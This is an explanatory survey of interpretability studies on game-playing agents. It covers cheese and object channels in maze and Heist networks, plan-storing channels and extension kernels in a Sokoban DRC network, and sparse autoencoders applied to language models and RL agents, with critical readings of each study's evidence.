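The same researchers trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

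An earlier post by members of the same team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), describes how they found their first cheese channel. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A team member looked through the channels that differed and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team then moved the cheese around in a maze editor and saw that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network followed it.

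This human-first search relied on visual judgement rather than a score such as Jaccard similarity, so a stricter or looser definition of "following" might have given a count of eight or fifteen channels.

A search for cheese-tracking channels in a different layer might have found none. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a maze network from the same family, also inspecting its channels by eye. Channels in the first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In a layer of the next block, several channels responded near the mouse that represents the agent, but none responded specifically to the cheese. Later layers can use only what earlier ones pass on, so information about the cheese must have been present in some form, perhaps spread over several channels.

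Mini and colleagues tested the 11 channels by resampling, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely action at the point where the routes split in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice largely through the cheese's position, though they also carry other information.

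A broader measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For random channels, the cheese's position in the other maze made little difference. It mattered for the cheese channels, but they had more than two-thirds of their full effect even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The researchers admit that the effect of position is weaker than they would expect if these channels carried only the cheese's position.

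The 40% figure may be higher than the whole-maze average partly because it comes from the squares where a change is most likely to show. These mazes have no loops, so the first step towards the cheese differs from the first step towards the corner only on squares along the path between the cheese and the corner. On every other square, an agent that switched destinations would take the same next step, so including those squares in the average dilutes the effect.

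### One activation out of 32,768

The 128 channels each output a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and changed nothing else. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

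(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of taking each correct step on the shortest path to the target. If the probabilities on a three-step path are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.432 and the score is about 0.76. Taking the root stops long paths from scoring lower simply because they have more steps.

On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Because this difference compounds, an agent with those probabilities at every step would be about four times as likely to complete a 20-step path without a mistake with all 11 channels edited, although still very unlikely to do so. Results also varied widely between squares. The edits worked best near the agent's usual route to the top right and often failed far from it.

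Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits besides these 11 channels. This is plausible because setting channel 55 to zero had only slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of the cheese. But the edits also imitated the effect of cheese on the network only crudely. They raised one activation per channel by the same amount, while real cheese may activate each channel by a different amount and at several locations.

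The 11 channels also differ in how they affect the agent. According to the earlier post, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether channel 55 should count as part of the agent's goal. One asked why it wasn't simply a record of where the cheese is. The researchers replied that by "motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a location, which would include a channel that encodes the location.

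Two results favour the narrower label, "cheese location". The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so something beyond channel 55 must determine whether it goes there. The researchers also computed the difference between activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it as the agent moved through the maze. In many mazes, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A difference computed in one maze also worked in others if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the difference had no clear effect, although it should have strengthened the cheese's attraction if it represented how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. The result makes more sense if the difference represented the cheese's location, because adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected.

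*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticises studies like this one for finding representations without analysing the algorithm that the network learned. Mini and colleagues did show that their channels affect behaviour, but the criticism is partly fair, because they didn't explain how the later layers convert a spot in channel 55 into a correct series of turns through a maze.

### Several targets in Heist

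In a game with only one target, it's hard to tell a unit that tracks an object from a unit that tracks a goal. In Heist, the agent may have to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, opening a lock with each one, before it can reach a gem. The red key can therefore be on screen long before the agent should go for it.

A more recent master's thesis used Heist to extend the maze study. Its author trained a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the CoinRun agent, for about 800 million steps. In the main experiment, the agent walked through a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm. At each step, the author recorded the network's activations four times, once each with a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem there, and kept the rest of the picture the same.

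In the maze study, particular channels tracked the cheese, but in the later convolutional layers of the Heist network, the same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels. As the agent walked, each channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object. The correlation of these activations between objects averaged 0.956 in one late layer and 0.931 in the last convolutional layer.

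Those correlations are weak evidence that the channels track the object. The walls and the agent's movements were identical in all four versions, and each average covered the whole grid, so even a channel that responded only to the agent's position would have a correlation of 1. The consistent differences in level are better evidence that the channels also carry information about the object.

If the level identifies the target, changing the level should change where the agent goes. The author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, then added the same number to every activation in a layer:

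| Layer | Number added | What the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | blue key, 93% of the time |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.40 | gem, 12% |

This simple change redirected the agent without destroying its ability to find its way, but activation levels didn't consistently correspond to particular objects. The agent went for the red key when activations were lower in the last convolutional layer, but when they were higher in the second. The author acknowledges that it's difficult to predict which value will lead to which object.

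### Places still to visit

To explain why adding 4.8 everywhere favours the green key, the author looks at how activations change during a normal game. At the start, some channels had strongly negative values along the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object jumped towards zero. In the last convolutional layer, channel 18's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one episode. Adding 4.8 may therefore make the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the agent has already collected the blue key and should go for the green one. The author admits that this doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 favours the red key.

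A second experiment, in the cross-shaped maze, tested the explanation more directly by setting the activations in three regions to zero. This should make those regions look as if the agent had nothing left to do there. The agent went to the remaining region in 100% of the tests. It avoided the altered regions even when the objects were shuffled between the arms. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behaviour, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

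These channels may therefore have a recognisable role after all, which is to mark places the agent still has to visit rather than specific objects such as the blue key or the gem. However, a collected object also disappears from the maze, so the jump towards zero could just reflect its absence. Adding a key the agent doesn't need could separate the two explanations, because only a channel that tracks objects should respond to it.

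### Looking for cleaner units in the Heist network

In the first layer of the Heist network, by contrast, five channels could each identify blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, another five could identify red keys and three could identify the gem. Colour probably makes this easy, because a channel can identify blue keys just by responding to their particular shade of blue.

Yet a linear probe on the whole first layer identified the agent's current target only 20.0% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 96.6% for the second layer and 99.3% for the second-to-last convolutional layer. This is surprising because a probe on the whole layer could copy the best single channel by giving the others a weight of zero. The two tests most likely measured different things, since a channel can detect a blue key without indicating whether the agent should go for it next. There may also have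 been too few examples for the probe to learn from so many activations.

To test whether the shared channels in later layers contained cleaner features in superposition, the author trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers, with four times as many features as channels. The autoencoders preserved the agent's performance almost perfectly, but their features behaved much like the original channels. Setting a single feature to different values at one location could send the agent to different objects. The author concludes that the sharing is how the network works, not a sign of polysemantic channels.

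This is reasonable evidence, although an autoencoder might not separate the objects even if the network represents them separately. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations with few active features. If four objects differ mainly in how strongly they activate the same channels, one feature with four levels can meet that objective better than four separate features can.

The author also warns that most successful edits to single channels or features needed activations above the 99.9th percentile of normal values. The author considers the experiment with zeros more convincing because zero is a normal value. But the combination of zeros could still be abnormal, because the 13 channels may never all be zero across a whole arm of the maze that still contains a key, even if each is often zero at some location.

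### What gives an object its own unit

Variety in training is the best-supported explanation for why some objects get their own units, but the main evidence is still the CoinRun ratings. The team tried to extend this explanation using randomly generated graphics, but the result was inconclusive because feature visualisation still did not work.

The CoinRun team found that cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 concentrated the object features in a single layer, rather than leaving them spread over several and mixed with less interpretable ones. A network may also have units for an object in some layers but not in others. The Heist network had detectors for individual objects in its first layer and channels shared between objects in later ones, while the maze networks seem to have had no cheese channels in the early layers and several halfway through.

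The Heist thesis suggests that agents with one target may develop dedicated channels, while agents with several may reuse the same ones. The maze and Heist results fit this, but the two networks also differed in depth and training. The CoinRun results fit less well, because that network had the same basic design as the Heist one but detected coins, buzzsaws and enemies largely with separate channels, possibly because those objects call for different responses. An agent should approach a coin and jump over a buzzsaw, whereas in Heist it does much the same thing with every key, at different times. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

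Some agents may not need such units. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The transformer receives a list of symbols instead of a picture, so it never has to recognise a cow or a piece of coal. Linear probes on its activations could predict what the agent would collect or make next, but no better than probes on the symbols, and adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't change what the agent pursued.

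The failed edits to activations are more informative than the probe results, because a probe can't do much better than the symbols if they already make the next item obvious, even if the network does represent a goal. Changing the weights did work. The author trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred the weights that changed most back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to perform as well as the retrained copy. The author thinks these weights strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow, rather than setting a goal that it plans towards.

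Testing whether the number of targets matters would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same network on versions of Heist with one key and with three, using several random seeds for each, and count the channels that respond to a single object. Repeating the training is essential because most of the Heist results come from one saved version of one agent, and the roles of individual channels drifted as its training continued.

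## Units that store plans in Sokoban

In Heist, some channels seemed to mark places the agent still had to visit. Channels in an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban hold more detail, indicating for each square whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction, sometimes dozens of moves ahead. One group of researchers found this information by guessing what a plan might look like and searching for it, and another by looking through the channels one at a time. Sokoban therefore offers the closest available comparison of human-first and model-first work on one kind of network.

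### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is stuck there, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. They come from Boxoban, a public collection sorted into unfiltered, medium and hard levels.

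Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning method. Their network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), learned only from reward. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no built-in search and no copy of the game's rules.

Most later work uses the version called DRC(3,3). It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and every channel outputs one number per square. The layers are recurrent, meaning they keep activations from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation in a row. Each run is called a tick.

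After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered levels it had not seen, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. In a later copy of the network, from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, six steps of waiting raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. A planner would benefit from extra time in this way, but the result doesn't show what the network does with that time.

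### Guessing what a plan would look like

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for a plan inside it. Sokoban's rules are local, since what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it. The researchers therefore guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

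- **Agent approach direction:** which way the agent will be moving when it next steps onto this square.
- **Box push direction:** which way the agent will next push a box off this square.

Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier states.

Their linear probes received only the 32 activations at a single square in a single layer. Because the answer for most squares is "never", the researchers used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values, instead of accuracy:

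| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The board itself | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The last row is an easy baseline to beat, because a probe on one square of the board gets only that square's contents, whereas the network's activations there already combine information from many squares. With a 3-by-3 patch as input, probes on the board scored 0.46 for the agent and 0.52 for boxes. Probes on the network's layers still scored far higher, at 0.88 to 0.90 for the agent and 0.94 to 0.95 for boxes.

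Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from a whole layer. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones but did only a little better than probes trained on the board itself. The network seems to store its plan as a map of the level rather than as a list of moves, or at least it has no such list that a linear probe can read.

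### How the plan develops

To see how the plan forms, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They read the plan with their probes after every tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved with more ticks.

The planned routes, drawn as arrows on the board, seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could reach only that target, and a few ticks later the plan sent the other box elsewhere. Bush and colleagues chose these examples from handmade levels, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

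Levels with corridors of different lengths give more systematic evidence. Each corridor has a box and a target at its far end, and another target with a box beside it at the entrance. The obvious first move is to push the nearer box onto the nearer target, but this blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridors were 2 squares long and three steps of waiting when they were 14 squares long. Longer corridors should need more time if the plan spreads a few squares per tick from the far end to the entrance.

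Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC(3,3) and found that it often gives itself extra time to compute. Before making a push it can't undo, it sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started. The plan their probes decoded changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

### Steering the agent with probes

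To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at every square of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

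Edits to the agent's own route succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route succeeded 56% to 81% of the time. Edits of similar size along random directions made the agent take the long route in about 30% of the agent levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. Random edits can evidently push the agent off the short route fairly often, which makes the 56% success rate less impressive.

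A second experiment avoids this problem because the edits had to improve the agent's play, which random edits would rarely do. It used 200 corridor levels that the agent couldn't solve without extra time. Adding a single arrow to the plan, either for stepping into the corridor or for pushing the nearer box out of the way, let the agent solve some of them immediately.

Results on ordinary levels were much weaker. On hard Boxoban levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited similar probe directions and redirected the agent's next move in 49.3% of attempts with the box probe, but only 7.1% with the agent probe. Their tests on simple levels suggest that the planned box routes take priority, and that the agent's own planned route matters mainly when the boxes leave its next move open. In Bush and colleagues' agent levels, all the boxes were in a separate part of the board, so no box route could conflict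 with the edit.

### Labelling all 96 channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines the same network as Taufeeque and colleagues, but through its channels instead of probes. The team looked at every channel in all three layers and sorted them by hand:

| Group | What the channels follow | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
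| Agent movement | squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | the next move, marked at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | the next move, marked on every square | 4 |
| Entity | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | nothing the team could identify | 21 |

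The 59 channels in the first three groups are called path channels. The next-action channels connect the plan to the agent's behaviour. One of the four grid channels picks out the first step of the planned route, a pooled channel copies that step across the whole board, and the last part of the network turns it into a move.

Many channels mark a push one or two squares away from where it will happen, and the team had to work out the shift for each channel. Some also use negative activations, such as a box-down channel that is strongly negative where a box will move down. A search that compared high activations with a concept at exactly the same square, as Network Dissection does, could have missed both kinds.

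The network is less well understood than the total of 75 labelled channels suggests. The notes on individual channels include "some box-left-moves?" and several uses of "unclear". To check the labels, the team fitted a linear model that predicted each channel's activation from the current board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. With the current board alone, it was 0.23 for combined channels and 0.16 for unlabelled ones. Adding future moves therefore helped about as much with the unlabelled channels as with the combined ones, which suggests that some of the 21 unlabelled channels also carry part of the plan in a form that people find hard to read. The team consider all these correlations lower bounds, since a linear model can't capture an activation that grows gradually or a route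 that the network later rejects.

### Plans for now and plans for later

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. In this invented example, @ is the agent, 1 and 2 are boxes, and T marks a target:

```
board          box-right        box-down
               (short-term)     (long-term)
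. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
. . 2 . .      0 0 0 0 0        0 0 1 0 0
@ 1 . . T      0 1 1 1 0        0 0 1 0 0
. . T . .      0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
```

The agent will first push box 1 right three times. Much later, after dealing with other boxes, it will push box 2 down twice. Both boxes cross the square in the middle of the third row, so the network needs to store a "right" for now and a "down" for later at that square. The short-term channels can't easily hold both, because an active short-term channel suppresses those for other directions at the same square. The long-term channel keeps the "down" until box 1 has passed. The suppression then ends, and the "down" moves into a short-term channel.

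Bush and colleagues' probes could not have found this arrangement because they predict only the next push off a square. Until box 1 has passed, the correct label for the shared square is "right", so a channel that already signalled "down" would look like a mistake.

### Comparing channels with probes

To test whether the path channels store the plan, the team set a channel's previous value to zero before each computation. The network could still compute a new value from the current board, but the channel couldn't carry anything over from earlier moves.

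| Channels without memory | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |

The second row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 would probably do more damage than erasing 37 even if all channels mattered equally. Erasing the path channels still caused a drop about four times as large as erasing the others.

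This is good evidence about where the plan persists between moves, but not about which channels matter overall. The other 37 channels include the next-action channels, which the network can recompute at every move and which almost completely determine what the agent does. When the team edited the pooled next-action channels to represent a different move, the agent made that move 99.7% of the time.

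The same kind of edit allows a direct comparison with the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained on this network:

| Edited plan | Through channels | Through probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

These scores are much higher than the 49.3% and 7.1% reported earlier for the same probes because they count the best of three attempts. At each step there are three directions the agent was not going to take, and an edit counts as a success if any of the three works. Taufeeque and colleagues used this rule because the agent resists pushes that would obviously ruin the level. But extra attempts alone raise the score. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.507³). The same calculation for the agent probe gives 20%, almost exactly its score. The channel scores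 follow the same rule, and the team give no average for single attempts.

For boxes, the channels' advantage is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. The levels may also have differed, because the probe scores come from hard levels and the channel study used medium ones by default. The difference for agent movement is too large to dismiss on these grounds. The team's explanation is that probes give weight to any channel that helps with prediction, including channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan. Editing along a probe's direction therefore changes some channels that have no effect on the move and may change too little in those that do. They add that agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they didn't exclude moves that push one, so 53.2% probably understates these channels' effect.

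The table doesn't show that model-first work would have succeeded alone. The team knew from the probes that the network stored a direction for each square, and they examined the channels with that in mind. One researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is an author of both probe studies and the channel study. Someone who had never heard of "box push direction" might have seen only faint lines on a grid. In the channels, the team then found details that the concept had left out, such as the separate storage of later moves.

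### Reading the planning method from the weights

With most channels labelled, the team could study how one affects another. Each channel influences other channels, or itself, at nearby squares through small grids of weights called kernels. If both channels have a known meaning, a person can often see what the kernel does to a route.

Routes begin at the boxes and targets, where kernels that read the board activate the path channels. Other kernels then extend them. A box that leaves one square to the right arrives on the next, so a forward kernel in a box-right channel spreads activation one square to the right. A backward kernel spreads it to the left. Here is an idealised row with a box at the left end and a target at the right:

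```
          box  .  .  .  .  .  target
start      1   0  0  0  0  1    0
then       1   1  0  0  1  1    0
then       1   1  1  1  1  1    0
```

The two ends meet in the middle to form a complete route. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Because the kernels for going straight are stronger, routes tend to turn only when something is in the way. These weights contain part of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a box ends up after a push, although nobody gave the network those rules.

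The kernels alone would extend a route past the target or into a wall. Channels that mark targets and kernels that take the board as input prevent this by adding negative values at those places.

The extension kernels also spread negative values. When a route reaches a dead end, negative activation travels back along it and weakens the steps that led there, so the plan can take another turning. When the team made the negative values at a wall positive in a 20-by-20 level, the planned route went straight through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for moments when a planned step beside a negative square suddenly lost more than half its activation. Making that square positive prevented the loss 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The team suggest that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, including choosing between routes.

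The choice between routes depends on short-term channels suppressing each other. In a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the team set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

This answered a question that the earlier probe study had left open. In that study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time or had a way to choose between them, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. Their probes were poorly suited to finding competing plans, because a probe that gives one answer per square shows only the plan that wins out there.

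The account also explains why the agent usually takes short routes. If the first route to connect a box to a target wins, short routes will usually win because they usually connect sooner. The agent could instead be comparing route lengths, since training penalised every extra move. To test the two explanations, the team loaded partly finished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the agent took the longer route. With three missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter. This is a single level, but the result is hard to explain if the network compares total lengths.

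### Solving a level sixteen times larger

The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. It could solve one maze-like level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It failed at the larger sizes because activation in the path channels faded along a route and disappeared after 10 to 15 squares.

In a simplified calculation, activation that shrinks to 85% of its strength with every square falls to about 4% after 20 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the factor per square from 0.85 to 1.02, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.19, and a signal that grows this quickly becomes hard to erase when the route turns out to be wrong.

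Scaling up the kernels that update the network's memory let it solve the 40-by-40 level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor as 1.4 in its main text, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the 1.4 version stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably right. The same factor increased the size of the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

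The team used the labels to diagnose the fault, but the repair didn't depend on them. Scaling all the kernels that update the memory, labelled or not, worked better than scaling only the path channels' kernels. The last part of the network accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so for this experiment the team replaced it with a small linear probe that reads the next move from the final layer. On ordinary boards, the probe gives the same move as the original part 77.9% of the time.

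### How far the channel labels generalise

The team studied one trained network closely and checked four others automatically, labelling a channel if it could predict a type of move with an AUC above 0.95. On the first network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1 of 0.74. The method found 38 such channels in the first network and between 28 and 36 in each of the others. All five networks had short-term channels, long-term channels and kernels that extend routes, and most showed clear suppression between directions.

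These checks make it unlikely that path channels are a fluke of one training run. They don't show that people could label three-quarters of the channels in the other four networks, because the automatic method looks only for the clearest types. A high AUC is also easier to reach here, because most squares never have a box pushed off them.

Even in the first network, some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and the team can't say what triggers the switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason. The team describe the 21 unlabelled channels as "not very useful", but didn't report ablating them separately from the other non-path channels.

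The design of the DRC may make its channels unusually readable. Every layer keeps the shape of the board, so a note about a square can stay at or near that square. The same weights run at every tick, which favours a plan that keeps the same format from one tick to the next. The network also computes each activation as

h = o × tanh(c),

separately for every channel and square, where c is the stored memory and o controls how much of it the channel passes on. As with ReLU, this gives single channels a special standing that mixtures of channels lack.

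Bush and colleagues' tests of other designs only partly address this. They could also read planned moves from single squares in a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory. Box routes became easier to read up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth, as if the network worked out the box routes first. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, box plans were readable mainly in layers 6 to 8. But the probes combined all the channels at a square, so the results don't show whether single channels in these networks have clear roles.

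## Single neurons compared with learned combinations of neurons

Single channels were good units to label in the Sokoban network, but they may not be in other networks. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, labelling individual neurons produces muddled labels, and some combinations of neurons may be easier to label. A common tool for finding such combinations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first.

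### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer of an invented platform-game agent has only two neurons, A and B, and has to signal coins, saws and keys:

```
          A    B
coin      1    0
saw       0    1
key       1    1
```

Neuron A is active for coins and keys, and neuron B for saws and keys, so neither has a simple label. Yet three small calculations recover the features:

coin = ReLU(A − B), saw = ReLU(B − A), key = ReLU(A + B − 1).

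With a key on screen, the first two give 0 and the third gives 1. But if a coin and a saw appear together and their activations add up, A and B are both 1, as they are for a key. The two situations then can't be distinguished from these activations, even by the agent's next layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states more generally that interference between features cancels out any benefit from superposition unless the features are rarely active.

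An SAE has to find such calculations without a list of concepts. Its first half, the encoder, turns the layer's activations x into feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, using weighted sums and ReLU as above. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and each d is a feature's direction, meaning how much it adds to each neuron. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

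average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

SAEs usually give every direction a length of 1, so the key's direction in the example is (0.71, 0.71). When A and B are both 1, the SAE can rebuild them without error from a coin activation of 1 and a saw activation of 1, or from a single key activation of 1.41. The activations add up to 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the key, even if the screen showed a coin and a saw.

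The penalty also makes activations too small. For a coin, with λ at 0.1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest when f is 0.95 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the highest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

The best-known early result came from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

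The learned features included separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. According to Anthropic's summary, a human rater who didn't know which were neurons and which were features scored the features much higher for interpretability. Artificially activating a feature also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

Researchers choose the size of an SAE in advance, so the figure of 4,096 isn't an estimate of how many features the model had. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072. Larger SAEs tend to split broad features into narrower ones.

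### An agent that tries one rule and then switches

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an SAE to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees a board of nine objects and has to put each one into one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. In this study there were two possible rules, both based on shape:

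| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent is a six-layer transformer whose input includes the current board and up to eight earlier moves with their results, but not the rule. Since no shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, one move is enough to identify the correct rule. In the published examples, the agent starts with a move that fits rule 2, such as putting a triangle in bucket 2. If the game rejects the move, the agent switches to rule 1. Tan and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

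They then trained an SAE on the transformer's activations at the points where it chooses a move, and looked for features that matched the chosen shape or bucket. For each feature and concept, they calculated precision, here the share of the feature's activations in which the concept was present. (They treat the concept as the truth and the feature as the prediction, the reverse of the definitions used earlier for testing labels.) For each concept, they grouped all the features with a precision of at least 0.8 and counted the group as active whenever any of its features was:

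| Concepts | Recall: share of the concept's decisions in which the group is active | Precision of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Features that individually have a precision of at least 0.8 have a precision of only 0.513 as a group, because their correct activations overlap while their mistakes fall in different places. Suppose the agent chooses bucket 2 in 250 of 1,000 decisions, and twenty features are each active in 50 of these and in 12 others, for a precision of 0.81. Together, they can easily cover all 250, since each decision needs only one active feature. But if their mistakes never coincide, the group is also active in 20 × 12 = 240 decisions where the agent does not choose bucket 2. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is 250/490, or 0.51.

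Perfect recall alone doesn't show that a group is selective, because a group that was always active would also have it. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, the always-active group would have a precision of 0.25. A typical real bucket group has a precision of 0.513, about twice as high, but must still be active in about half of all decisions.

The SAE's training may also have raised the bucket scores, because it included a term that rewarded features for predicting the agent's action, and the bucket is part of the action. Some features may also have qualified by luck if Tan and colleagues selected and scored them on the same decisions. The SAE had more than 8,700 features, and a feature active in only one sampled decision has a precision of 1 for the bucket the agent chose there.

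The individual features are more informative. One is active at the start of games when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is trying out rule 2 before it has any evidence. Another follows successful moves of squares into bucket 2, which are correct only under rule 1. But these descriptions come from each feature's 64 highest activations, and Tan and colleagues didn't change any feature to see whether the agent's choice changed. They also didn't run the same search on the transformer's neurons, so the study can't show that an SAE was necessary.

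### Fewer features than neurons in Ms. Pac-Man

Results from an agent for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man cast doubt on whether SAEs are always necessary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the last 512-neuron layer of a small deep Q-network. About 80% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in 1,000 test games. The roughly 400 remaining features were fewer than the neurons whose mixed signals they were meant to separate.

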